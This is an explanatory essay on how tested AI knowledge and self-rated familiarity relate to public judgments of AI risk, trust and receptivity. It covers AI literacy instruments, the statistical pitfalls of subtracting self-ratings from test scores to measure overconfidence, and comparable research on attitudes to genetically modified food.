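# How factual knowledge and felt familiarity shape public judgments of AI risk

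## What is the difference between knowing about AI and feeling familiar with it?

Public judgments of AI risk are the views that non-specialists hold about how dangerous artificial intelligence is and how much people should rely on it. Researchers have long asked whether knowledge changes such views, both for AI and for earlier technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified food. They measure knowledge either by testing people or by asking them to rate their own understanding. Both measures are called "knowledge", but they agree only loosely, and treating them as the same thing causes much confusion.

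Two invented people illustrate the difference. Marta, a retired librarian, has read a couple of books about AI but seldom uses a chatbot. She gets nine questions right on a ten-question test. She knows that a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) learns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers, and that a fluent answer can still be false. When a survey asks her to rate her understanding from 1 to 7, she picks 2, because reading the books mostly made her aware of how much there is to learn. Colin, who sells houses, uses a chatbot every working day to write listings and emails. He rates his understanding at 6 and gets four questions right on the same test.

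Marta has more factual knowledge, which is what a person knows about a subject as measured by a test with right answers. Colin has more felt familiarity, which is how well a person says they know or understand the subject. Many researchers call these objective and subjective knowledge. Colin also ranks higher on use, meaning how often a person works with AI tools. Surveys often mix use with felt familiarity, and Colin's use probably does add to his felt familiarity. But a radiologist may work all day with software that flags suspicious scans and still feel that she has no idea how it does so.

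Colin is also overconfident, in that his felt familiarity is higher than his factual knowledge warrants. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, use much the same definition for attitudes to genetics, and they measure the gap by subtracting one score from the other. This subtraction is problematic because quiz points and rating-scale points have no natural unit in common. Overconfidence in this sense is also distinct from the Dunning-Kruger effect, a further claim about who is overconfident and why, which holds that the least competent people overestimate their competence the most. As Fonseca and colleagues point out, a person may simply have accepted a false statement and then reasoned from it competently.

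### Fear, distrust and unwillingness

We can't yet infer what Marta and Colin think of AI, and the word "attitude" also covers several things. Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a technology's harms are. Trust is willingness to rely on an AI system, or on the companies and officials responsible for it. Receptivity is willingness to use AI or to have it carry out tasks. Colin might expect AI to put half his colleagues out of work, rely on his chatbot's spelling without checking it, distrust the company that makes it, and still use it every morning. These are compatible, just as many people drive to work while considering driving dangerous and thinking poorly of car manufacturers.

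Researchers do not always distinguish between knowing about AI and feeling familiar with it. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than a hundred times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. It sometimes meant confidence that a machine works and sometimes faith in the institution behind it.

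American polls from 2026 show that widespread use of AI can coexist with widespread pessimism about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of US adults now use chatbots and roughly one in four use them daily. In the same survey, 40 percent expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years and 16 percent expect a positive one (ABC News, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). Those totals don't show how many users are pessimists, but an Elon University poll shows that use overlaps with at least one kind of worry. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 percent of adults had used a language model in the past week and that 69 percent expect AI to weaken the bonds between people, so at least 34 percent must belong to both groups.

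In the Pew survey, adults under 50 use chatbots more than older adults do, but adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group. Among them, 48 percent expect harm to society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. This pattern does not fit well with the idea that use reduces fear, but young adults differ from older adults in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how use affects any one person.

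People can be willing to accept AI in a field and still be uncomfortable with it, so a survey that measures only one of these can give an incomplete picture of public opinion. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that Americans were generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks, as long as humans oversee it. In the same survey, 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable.

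Trust in AI companies and confidence in government regulation are separate attitudes, and both depend on more than knowledge or familiarity. In a CNN poll, 69 percent of Americans trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share among Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. Changes in what each group knew about AI probably don't explain these opposite shifts.

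A finding that knowledge "improves attitudes to AI" is hard to interpret unless we know which knowledge and which attitude were measured. A lesson on how chatbots work might make someone more eager to use them without changing their distrust of the companies, and might also give them something new to worry about.

### The deficit model and its main test

The traditional account of how knowledge affects these judgments is called, somewhat pejoratively, the deficit model. On this view, people fear a technology because they lack facts about it, so teaching them the facts will reduce the fear. Part of the fear is supposedly fear of the unknown, and part comes from factual mistakes. For example, someone who believes that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes has a reason to avoid them, and learning that all tomatoes contain genes removes that reason. Applied to AI, the model implies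 that Marta should be calmer than Colin.

An easily missed premise of the model is that the facts are reassuring. Its defenders expected informed citizens to move toward expert opinion, and they had in mind technologies that experts mostly favored.

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) carried out the best-known test in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*. They collected the raw data from 193 nationally representative surveys conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. This let them apply the same statistical controls to every survey and avoid the bias that arises when journals prefer to publish positive results. Each survey included a short quiz, with true-or-false items such as "all radioactivity is man-made", and questions about attitudes toward science in general or a particular technology. For each pairing of quiz and attitude, the researchers estimated how favorability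 changed with quiz score among people of the same age, sex and level of education, which gave them 499 estimates to pool.

The average was 0.08. This is a standardized regression coefficient, though writers on the subject usually call it a correlation. It means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the quiz are, on average, 0.08 standard deviations more favorable, other things equal. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a person who moves from the 50th to the 84th percentile in knowledge would be expected to move from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile in favorability. The effect is very small, but it remained statistically significant when Allum and colleagues added 200 hypothetical null results to allow for surveys they might have missed, which lowered the average to 0.05.

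The link between knowledge and attitudes also varied by subject. It was 0.14 for science in general and not reliably different for nuclear power and genetic medicine, but it was close to zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. Subject mattered far more than country, which accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between estimates. General science knowledge did not predict attitudes to modified food, but knowledge of biology and genetics had a modest positive link with them. This is a good reason to test people's knowledge of AI itself when studying their attitudes to it.

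The negative figure for the environment needs careful interpretation. One statement in those surveys was that modern science will solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life", and agreement counted as a favorable attitude. A well-informed person can disagree because they doubt such a large promise, without being afraid of science. Most of these scales measured approval, with danger as one component among several, so the leading test of the deficit model only partly tests whether facts reduce fear.

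Several of the same researchers later ran a similar analysis on a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*). People with higher science literacy had more favorable attitudes to science, with a standardized coefficient of 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14 for attitudes to science in general. The relationship was positive in every country except Morocco. People who said they knew more about science also had more favorable attitudes, and literacy and self-rated knowledge each still predicted attitudes when the researchers included both in the same model.

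That last result bears on the difference between Marta and Colin, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the sample suggests. The literacy measure rested on three questions that the survey's designers had written for other purposes. One asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine. Another read out a definition of science and asked how much of it the respondent had understood, which is a self-rating rather than a test. The two measures being compared therefore partly measured the same thing.

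Neither study can establish the direction of causation, because people who like science may choose to learn more about it. Whether teaching people facts changes their minds is a separate question that critics of the deficit model have raised forcefully.

### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein studied why lay people's ranking of dangers differs so much from the death statistics. In what became known as the psychometric approach, they had people rate thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to nuclear power, on nine qualities. These included whether exposure is voluntary, whether the person exposed can control the outcome, whether the hazard is new, whether harm is immediate or delayed, and how well scientists and the people exposed understand the hazard. People rated nuclear power at or near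 the bad end of every scale.

Research in this tradition found that such qualities cluster along two dimensions. One is dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The other is unfamiliarity, which combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. People tend to judge hazards that score high on these dimensions as risky, regardless of how many deaths they cause. When researchers repeated the original study with US residents almost forty years later, the ranking of hazards had changed little and the same two dimensions explained it, though dread had more influence than before.

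If novelty and poor understanding make a hazard seem worse, then people should find AI less threatening once it no longer feels new or mysterious to them. The feeling matters here because the raters were reporting how things seemed to them. The psychometric account therefore predicts that Colin will be calmer than Marta, even with only four right answers, while the deficit model predicts the opposite.

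The inference has two weak points. First, dread is a separate dimension from familiarity, so a hazard can become familiar and still be dreaded. Someone who works with AI every day may still think it could escape human control. Second, the classic studies compared different hazards and found that unfamiliar technologies seem riskier than familiar ones. Showing that the people who feel most familiar with a single technology fear it least would require separate evidence that compares people.

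### Four rival predictions

The evidence on AI can now be set against four predictions:

- Facts calm. This is the deficit model. Higher test scores should go with lower risk perception, and perhaps with more trust and receptivity, whatever people believe about their own understanding.
- Facts alarm. To learn how a technology works is also to learn how it fails. Allum and colleagues cite British work in which people who knew more science were less favorable to research on human embryos, and Sturgis and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about biofuels saw more risk in them. For AI, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records an average rise of 6 percentage points in the audience's estimate of that risk.
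- Familiarity calms. This is the psychometric prediction, and it concerns self-ratings. People who feel that they understand AI should see less danger in it, even when they do badly on the test.
- Familiarity only makes existing views stronger. Fonseca and colleagues propose that the more people believe they understand a science, the more confident they will be in accepting or rejecting it. On this view Colin's 6 out of 7 does not reveal whether he is an enthusiast or an opponent, only that he is unlikely to be lukewarm.

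Some of these predictions can be true together. Knowing more facts about AI might make people more worried, while feeling familiar with it makes them less so. A survey that measured only one of these, or combined them into a single "AI knowledge" score, could miss both effects. The fourth prediction is the easiest to overlook because it requires a different kind of analysis. If felt familiarity pushes people toward both extremes, a graph of familiarity against attitude is U-shaped, with the most confident people at either end. A researcher who fits a straight line through it may find almost no slope and wrongly conclude that felt familiarity makes no difference.

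## How are knowledge and familiarity measured, and do the two agree?

Researchers measure factual knowledge of AI with multiple-choice tests and felt familiarity with rating scales. Tests are the newer method. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a mid-2024 review that found 16 published measures of "AI literacy", of which 13 asked people to rate themselves and three tested what they knew. Many older findings about AI literacy are therefore about felt familiarity.

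### Questions with right answers

*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, a 20-question test for university students. One question asks which statement best describes a large language model. The correct answer is that it predicts the next word from the words before it. The wrong options are that it summarizes large volumes of web content, translates text into several languages at once, or fills in the blanks in ready-made templates. Colin could easily choose the option about web content, because he has watched his chatbot summarize web pages and nothing in his daily use would correct him.

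Jin and colleagues tried 25 questions on 200 students and dropped five that did too little to separate strong students from weak ones. This makes the remaining questions more consistent with one another, but it doesn't guarantee that they measure anything useful. Better evidence comes from 83 students who also completed learning tasks with a chatbot's help. Students with higher test scores did better on the tasks. Students' ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT did not predict success once the researchers accounted for test scores.

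The AI Competency Objective Scale, or AICOS, is a longer test for German-speaking adults. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) reduced a pool of 282 questions, taken mostly from earlier tests and online courses, to 51. Some are direct, such as "What is a 'prompt'?" Others require applying an idea to a short scenario. The scores follow roughly the pattern expected of a knowledge test. People with a background in computer science or more education score higher, and the scores correlate at .58 with scores on a set of questions from two other AI tests. A later version has 12 questions, of which the typical adult gets eight right.

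Not every question on these tests has a factual answer. One of the 20 GLAT questions is whether we should restrict what generative AI produces. Two of the options are yes, to save computing power or to stop harmful content from spreading, and two are no, for the sake of innovation or users' freedom. Whichever option earns the point, it rewards a political opinion, so someone could get a higher knowledge score because they worry about harmful content. One question can't distort the total score very much, but a researcher who wants to know whether knowledge predicts risk perception should leave it out.

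Other questions have marked answers that experts still dispute. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) gives an example that asks test-takers to pick the false statement about generative AI. The marked answer is that it has "a deep understanding of the content it generates". Many experts would agree that this is false, but Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the neural networks behind these systems, has said publicly that they do understand, so he would presumably be marked wrong. People who think AI understands may also be more likely to fear it. If so, marking them wrong will link higher knowledge scores to less fear for a reason that has little to do with learning facts.

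### Statements about oneself

Two widely used rating scales are SNAIL (the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy) and MAILS (the Meta AI Literacy Scale). On SNAIL, respondents rate how far each of 31 statements about their abilities applies to them, such as being able to describe how machine learning models are trained, validated and tested. Their answers give separate scores for technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. MAILS covers similar topics, including recognizing AI and thinking about its ethics, and people rate ten abilities from 0 to 10 in its short version.

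Nobody checks whether respondents could give the description. When Marta rates the statement about training and testing, she may think of everything her books left out and choose a low number. Colin may remember hearing that chatbots are trained on the internet and choose a high one. Both are answering honestly, but they differ in what they think "being able to describe" requires, and the scale doesn't define it.

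Rating scales can also measure things other than felt familiarity. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked teachers to respond to statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", which is a plain self-rating. Other statements were "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks", which frequent users will find easier to endorse, and "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology", which is closer to an attitude. If a study using such a scale found that people with higher AI literacy are more wary of AI, that would be partly because the scale counts caution about AI as literacy.

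### How closely scores and ratings agree

Few researchers have given the same people both a test and a rating scale. The main results are these:

| People | Test | Self-rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 German-speaking adults (2024) | An earlier test for university students | MAILS | .21 |
| 514 adults in Germany (2025) | AICOS, 51 questions | MAILS, short version | .04 |
| 2,131 German-speaking adults (2026) | AICOS, 12 questions | MAILS, short version | .05 |
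| 288 teachers in Taiwan (2026) | 18 questions on three topics | 13 statements on four topics | .07 to .24 |

Verí pooled the three German-language results and obtained an average correlation of .055, with a 95 percent interval from −.047 to .156. This is a weak correlation. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with the higher self-rating would also have the higher test score about 52 percent of the time. Even at .24, the highest correlation in the table, this would be true only about 58 percent of the time.

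Measurement error explains little of why the correlation is so low. Random error in either measure weakens any correlation between them, but AICOS and the short MAILS are both fairly reliable (.83 and .77 on a scale where 1 means no random error), and the standard correction for error raises the 2025 result only from .04 to .05. AICOS also agrees well with other tests, as we saw. Markus and colleagues wanted a correlation with self-ratings of no more than .20 and counted the low figure in the test's favor, because they had set out to measure something other than people's beliefs about themselves.

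There are better reasons to be cautious about the pooled figure. All three results come from one research group and use some version of MAILS, so they may not apply to self-ratings in general. The largest study supplies 77 percent of the weight in the average, and its published numbers are inconsistent. With 2,131 people, a correlation of .05 should have a p-value of about .02, but the published value is .11, possibly because fewer people completed both measures. When Verí leaves this study out, the average rises to .107, but two studies are too few to give a useful interval around it.

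The Taiwanese study is valuable because different researchers ran it with different instruments. The German test and rating scale may have disagreed simply because they covered different things. Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem by building their test and rating scale from the same framework of concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. The test questions describe realistic classroom situations. One asks which task calls for a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied. The correct answer is brainstorming new designs for a video game character.

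Teachers' self-ratings agreed only slightly better with their test scores when the two covered the same content. The highest of the twelve correlations was .24, between teachers' ratings of their grasp of concepts and their scores on conceptual questions. Their ratings of how well they use AI correlated at .18 with scores on the conceptual questions and at .10 with scores on the questions about practical and ethical use, which should have matched better.

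Zhang and colleagues then used a clustering method to sort the 288 teachers into six profiles. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored poorly, while another group of 59 gave themselves low ratings but had near-average scores. A third group of 40 were high on both measures, and a fourth group of 47 scored well but gave themselves average ratings. The remaining 99 fell into two groups close to the average on everything. Teachers therefore underestimated themselves at least as often as they overestimated themselves.

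These profiles follow almost automatically from the low correlations, so they need not reflect distinct types of people. If ratings and scores were completely unrelated, a quarter of the teachers would still rate themselves above the median while scoring below it. The profiles are also relative, because the researchers standardized both measures before clustering. A teacher in the overestimating group rates her knowledge higher than her colleagues rate theirs and scores lower than they do. The data can't show whether she thinks she knows more than she does.

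When Zhang and colleagues analyzed teachers with and without earlier AI instruction separately, they found a group of mild overestimators only among those who had received it. In their discussion, they nevertheless associate instruction with more balanced self-assessment. The evidence that instruction leads to either overestimation or more balanced self-assessment is thin, because the two sets of teachers may have differed before the instruction.

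Among the German speakers and Taiwanese teachers studied so far, people's ratings of their own AI knowledge are a very poor guide to their test scores. The result could differ elsewhere, but measuring only one of the two does not justify conclusions about the other.

### A misleading label

This is easy to forget when both measures are called "AI literacy". A widely reported experiment on ChatGPT shows how much people's estimates of their performance can differ from their actual scores. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 adults in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, they solved 13 problems but believed they had solved 16.5. People who had tackled the same problems without AI in an earlier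 study averaged 9.5.

At the end, participants filled in SNAIL. Those who scored higher on technical understanding tended to overestimate their results by more, with a correlation of .21. In a second study, 245 of the 452 participants used ChatGPT and filled in SNAIL. The correlation was almost the same, .20, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment.

The paper's abstract describes the people with high scores as having "more technical knowledge of AI", but they had only said that they understood AI, and nobody tested them. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that people with limited knowledge may overestimate their expertise.

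Later accounts have kept the label and built on it. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls the effect very striking and suggests that AI literacy might be too technical to help people work well with AI. Renstrom (2026), in a commentary for the Boston radio station WBUR, attributes the poorer self-assessment to people with "greater technical knowledge about AI". In this experiment, Colin would have counted as highly AI-literate and Marta as barely literate, but a reader of these accounts could reasonably conclude that courses on how AI works make people worse judges of themselves.

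The data better fit a more modest interpretation, that people who rate themselves highly on one thing tend to rate themselves highly on another. Self-rated technical understanding was almost unrelated to the number of problems participants solved (−.06 in the first study and −.04 in the second). However, participants who rated their understanding higher also tended to guess that they had solved more problems. By a rough calculation from the published figures, those guesses account for about four fifths of the link between self-rated understanding and overestimation. Participants also completed SNAIL after the problems, so some may have rated their understanding of AI more generously because they thought they had done well.

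The effect is small. Out of 20 problems, people one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated their results by about 0.8 of a problem more than the average participant did. The university's headline also goes beyond what the second study supports. In that study, ChatGPT users overestimated their results by 3.8 problems, and people who worked without it by 3.9.

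### Why subtraction misleads

Even when the test score and the self-rating are both sound measures, subtracting the first from the second to study overconfidence is open to two objections. The scores have no common unit, and McIntosh and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection that would remain even if they did.

Call the self-rating S and the test score K, so that overconfidence is S − K. The trouble begins when the researcher asks whether people who know less are more overconfident, because K is now on both sides of the comparison. Suppose that S has no relation to K whatsoever, as if people had drawn their self-ratings out of a hat. Then the covariance of S − K with K is just −var(K), and the variance of S − K is var(S) + var(K). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

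correlation of S − K with K = −sd(K) / √(var(S) + var(K)).

When S and K have equal variances, this correlation is −1/√2, or about −.71. Very few correlations in psychology are that strong, yet this one came from random numbers. A researcher who saw it might well conclude that the least knowledgeable people are the most overconfident.

The problem remains even when people have some insight into what they know. If S and K have equal variances and correlate at r, the correlation between overconfidence and knowledge is −√((1 − r)/2). With r at .50, far higher than any figure in the table above, that correlation is still −.50.

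On a quiz about Covid, people at every level of knowledge rate themselves at about 7 out of 10. The bottom quarter get 35 percent of the questions right and the top quarter get 55 percent. If we read a rating of 7 as a claim to know 70 percent of the answers, the bottom quarter are overconfident by 35 points and the top quarter by 15. The least informed look more than twice as overconfident as the best informed, but the difference comes entirely from the quiz scores, since both groups rate themselves about the same.

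If we replace some hard questions with easy ones, so that everyone's score rises by 20 points, the bottom quarter overrate themselves by 15 points and the top quarter, who now score 75 percent, underrate themselves by 5. Changing the quiz has produced the classic Dunning-Kruger pattern.

The description is accurate in the sense that the least knowledgeable quarter rate themselves as highly as everyone else, which may matter if they are about to give medical advice. But the numbers don't support the idea that ignorance inflates people's opinion of themselves, because self-ratings are the same at every level of knowledge.

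The same arithmetic affects correlations with attitudes. Suppose knowledge about vaccines correlates at .30 with willingness to be vaccinated, and self-rated knowledge is unrelated to both. If knowledge and self-ratings have equal variances, overconfidence (self-rating minus knowledge) will correlate at −.21 with willingness. We could then report that people who are less willing to be vaccinated are more overconfident, even though the correlation arises only because they know less.

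In the ChatGPT experiment, participants guessed how many of 20 problems they had solved. Guesses and results share a unit, so the average overestimate of about 3.5 problems is meaningful. The overestimate correlated with the number solved at −.43, but this does not show that weaker performers were worse at judging how they had done. Given how widely the guesses and results varied, completely uninformed guesses would have produced a correlation of about −.61. The observed correlation is weaker because participants had some idea of how well they had done.

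### Better ways to measure overconfidence

The simplest remedy is to enter the test score and the self-rating as separate predictors in one regression instead of subtracting one from the other. The regression estimates what each contributes while holding the other constant. In effect, it compares people who have the same test score but rate themselves differently, and people who rate themselves the same but have different scores. Subtraction assumes that an extra point of self-rating has exactly the same effect on an attitude as one point less of knowledge, and a regression can test that assumption. In the imaginary vaccine example, it would attribute the whole effect to knowledge and none to self-ratings.

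This method tends to underestimate the effect of knowledge, because a short test measures knowledge with considerable error. Where self-ratings track real knowledge, some of the missing effect can appear as an effect of self-ratings. For AI they barely track it, so this bias should be small, but it could be larger in fields where people judge their own knowledge better. A standard regression will also miss a U-shaped pattern unless the researcher adds a term that allows for a curve.

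A second approach is to ask people how confident they are after each question. Someone who is sure of her right answers and doubtful about her wrong ones knows where her knowledge ends, however many questions she gets right. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100. In the first study, average confidence was 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. Researchers summarize such ratings by calculating how often a person's confidence in a correct answer exceeds their confidence in an incorrect one, where .50 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was .62, and 36 of the 246 participants did no better than chance.

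Because these figures involve no subtraction, they also allow a fairer test of whether people who claim to understand AI judge themselves less well. Self-rated technical understanding had no reliable relation to this kind of discernment in the first study (−.10), but it was associated with poorer discernment in the second (−.21). The original claim may therefore have some truth to it, if we limit it to felt familiarity.

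Confidence ratings take time to collect, and they can't replace a measure of felt familiarity because they concern particular answers rather than the subject as a whole. Subtracting the percentage of correct answers from the average confidence rating also repeats the earlier mistake of including knowledge on both sides of the comparison.

The third method infers overconfidence from wrong answers, so it needs no ratings. Many science quizzes let people answer "don't know", and someone who gives a wrong answer has passed up the chance to admit ignorance. If two people each get six questions right out of twelve, but one gets the other six wrong while the other says "don't know" six times, the first seems overconfident. *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes towards science* (Lackner, Francisco and colleagues, 2023) applied this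 idea to four large surveys from Europe and the United States that span 30 years. It found that overconfidence peaked among people with intermediate knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes to science.

This contradicts the usual account of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who know least are the most overconfident. It also makes intuitive sense, since a little learning could raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge. But guessing may explain some of the pattern. On a true-or-false quiz of twelve questions, a person who knows nothing and guesses every time will get about six right. That puts her in the middle of the range, with about six wrong answers and no "don't knows". An equally ignorant person who answers "don't know" every time scores zero. Some of the overconfidence in the middle may therefore belong to people who know very little.

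Readiness to guess also depends on temperament and on how hard the interviewer pushes for an answer. For AI, researchers can't apply the method to existing GLAT scores because the test's questions offer four substantive options and no "don't know".

### Answers that go out of date

The right answers on tests of AI knowledge change over time, which is rarely a problem for tests of basic physics. Markus and colleagues warn that technical advances could make some AICOS questions obsolete and that the test will need periodic revision.

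GLAT, which dates from late 2024, already has a question whose intended answer is doubtful. Students must judge whether it is true that a language model is unlikely to give an accurate summary of the latest financial trends in real time. Jin and colleagues wrote the question to test whether students know about the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, so the intended answer is "true". A model on its own still has a cutoff, but the chatbots that people now use can search the web. A student who has seen one report this morning's share prices has good reason to answer "false", and would be marked wrong.

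A change in the law can make the answer to a knowledge question wrong. One AI questionnaire includes the statement that the law requires AI content to be labelled, and counts "false" as the correct answer. That was reasonable when few places had such a law, but China has required labels since September 2025, and the labelling duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply in August 2026. The EU Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Organizations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, must disclose that the content is artificial.

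The European rules don't require publishers to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. They also exempt private individuals who use AI for personal purposes from the disclosure duty. The statement is therefore still false as a claim about all AI content everywhere. But a respondent in Germany who answers "true" may well have the new law in mind, and one who answers "false" may never have heard of it. The item no longer separates informed respondents from uninformed ones, and researchers who want to keep it will have to specify a country and a kind of content.

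## Do the strongest opponents of genetic engineering know less than they think?

Genetically modified (GM) food is a good subject for studying overconfidence because most scientists and much of the public disagree about its safety. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 88 percent of scientists said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of US adults. The deficit model attributes this gap to a lack of knowledge. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least*, argued that the strongest opponents lack knowledge without realizing it.

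### Opposition in three countries

In December 2017, the researchers surveyed 501 adults representative of the US population in gender, education, income and ethnicity. Respondents rated their opposition to GM food and their concern about it, each from 1 (none) to 7 (extreme). The two ratings correlated at .88, so the researchers averaged them. Respondents then rated their understanding of GM food and judged 15 statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", on a seven-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". Each answer scored from −3 (confident and wrong) to 3 (confident and right), so totals could range from −45 to 45.

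Each additional point of opposition went with 1.35 fewer points on the test and about a quarter of a point more in self-rated understanding. The expected test score falls by about 8 points between no opposition and extreme opposition, while the self-rating rises by about 1.6. The published statistics imply correlations with opposition of about −.21 for test scores and .29 for self-ratings. Correcting one confident mistake adds 6 points to a person's score, so an 8-point difference is modest, and many strong opponents must have outscored people who had no objection to GM food. Still, the pattern held when the researchers counted answers simply as right or wrong, and when they controlled for education.

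Fernbach and colleagues also subtracted test scores from self-ratings, a method open to the objections described earlier. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the subtraction, because the two measures moved in opposite directions when the researchers analyzed them separately.

How well people judged their own knowledge also varied with how strongly they were opposed. Among respondents with little or moderate opposition, those who scored higher on the test rated their understanding higher, but among the most extreme opponents, those who scored higher rated their understanding lower.

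An earlier survey, from July 2016, covered 540 people in the United States, 500 in France and 519 in Germany. It used a ten-question quiz about genetics, a five-point self-rating, and twelve questions about opposition that ranged from buying GM products to joining a public demonstration. Felt familiarity rose with opposition in all three countries. Quiz scores clearly fell as opposition rose in the United States, but the French and German declines were too small to distinguish from zero.

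Fernbach and colleagues think these two results are probably false negatives. In a much larger European survey from 2005 that used the same quiz, stronger opponents scored reliably lower in 20 of 25 countries, including France (−.16) and Germany (−.18). This is a reasonable argument, but the evidence that strong opponents feel better informed is still more consistent than the evidence that they are worse informed.

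The researchers then checked whether question order had produced the result, since someone who has just declared extreme opposition might feel obliged to claim some expertise. When 537 online participants rated their understanding first, the results were almost identical.

Another 505 people answered questions about gene therapy, which alters genes in a patient's body to treat disease. They were less opposed to it than the main sample was to GM food, averaging 3.07 compared with 4.54, but the extreme opponents again scored lower and rated themselves higher.

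In the December 2017 survey, the researchers asked 499 US adults about climate change and measured how far each person's views departed from the scientific consensus that humans are causing it. People who departed further from the consensus had slightly lower test scores and slightly higher self-ratings, but unlike with GM food, neither trend was statistically significant. Fernbach and colleagues attribute the difference to politics. Among liberals and moderates, people who knew less were further from the consensus, as with GM food, but this was not true of conservatives. When people adopt their party's position on a subject, their own knowledge may matter less.

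### What the quiz left out

People in the main survey rated their understanding of GM food, but the 15-statement test used general science as a proxy for their actual knowledge of it. Only five of the statements concerned genetics, and these included basic facts such as "All plants and animals have DNA".

An organic farmer who strongly opposes GM food may have spent years reading about seed patents, herbicide-resistant crops and labelling rules. She would have some justification for rating her understanding of GM food at 6 out of 7. But if she has forgotten what she learned at school about electrons, the study will count her as someone who knows little and thinks she knows a lot.

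She is probably not typical. When Fernbach and colleagues asked the 537 online participants for the main reason behind any opposition or concern, 73 percent chose food safety or health, and extreme opponents were more likely than moderate ones to do so. The results were nearly the same when the researchers used only the five genetics questions. Basic genetics is relevant to whether a modified tomato is safe to eat, though it has little bearing on who should own the seeds. Even so, a low score on a genetics quiz doesn't necessarily mean that someone is ignorant about GM food.

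Studies with more specific questions give some support to the original finding. Rihn, Khachatryan and Wei (2021), in *Perceived subjective versus objective knowledge*, studied how much people would pay for fruit plants labeled as certified not genetically modified. In an online experiment, 1,680 participants chose between plants at different prices, and another 149 bid for plants in an auction where the winner had to pay. Participants rated their knowledge of the certification and answered three true-or-false questions about it. Those who rated their knowledge highly but scored low were willing to pay the most for the label, and those who were low on both would pay the least.

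In this study, the test and the self-rating at least covered the same topic. But the test had only three questions, and the online participants averaged 1.87 correct answers, when guessing alone would give 1.5. The "low knowledge" group must have included many people who were merely unlucky in their guesses.

*An empirical investigation of the role of knowledge in public opinion* reports a US telephone survey that measured knowledge about GM food in several ways. On every measure, people who knew more were more approving. In a regression that combined the measures, only knowledge about potentially threatening aspects of GM food still predicted greater approval. This is the opposite of what we would expect if learning about a technology's dangers made people fear it. However, the whole model explained only 8 percent of the variation in approval.

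### A scale with two ends

On the opposition scale in the main US survey, an enthusiast for GM food and a person with no view of it would both choose 1, so the scale can't show whether strong supporters also feel well informed. They may, since self-rated understanding rose slightly at the lowest levels of opposition, and a curve fitted the self-ratings better than a straight line in all four of the GM food and gene therapy studies.

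Fonseca and colleagues examined this directly with a survey of 2,051 UK adults from June 2021. Respondents said how far they agreed that claims about the benefits of genetic science are greatly exaggerated, and that the people in charge of it can't be trusted to act in society's interests. The researchers scored each answer from −2 (strong agreement) to 2 (strong disagreement), so positive scores meant a favorable attitude. They measured the strength of an attitude by its distance from zero.

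Six questions measured felt familiarity, including some that asked people how well they understood terms such as "DNA" and "PCR". Felt familiarity correlated with attitude strength at .24 for the statement about trust and .30 for the one about exaggeration. Controlling for age, education, religiosity and politics reduced these correlations only slightly. The graph of felt familiarity against attitude was U-shaped, as the fourth of our rival predictions implies. For trust, a straight line explained 2.5 percent of the variation and a curve explained 6.6 percent. For exaggeration, the figures were 3.5 and 8.7 percent.

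The U was steeper on the favorable side. Felt familiarity correlated with attitude at .27 and .33 from neutral to strongly favorable, and at −.13 and −.17 from neutral to strongly hostile.

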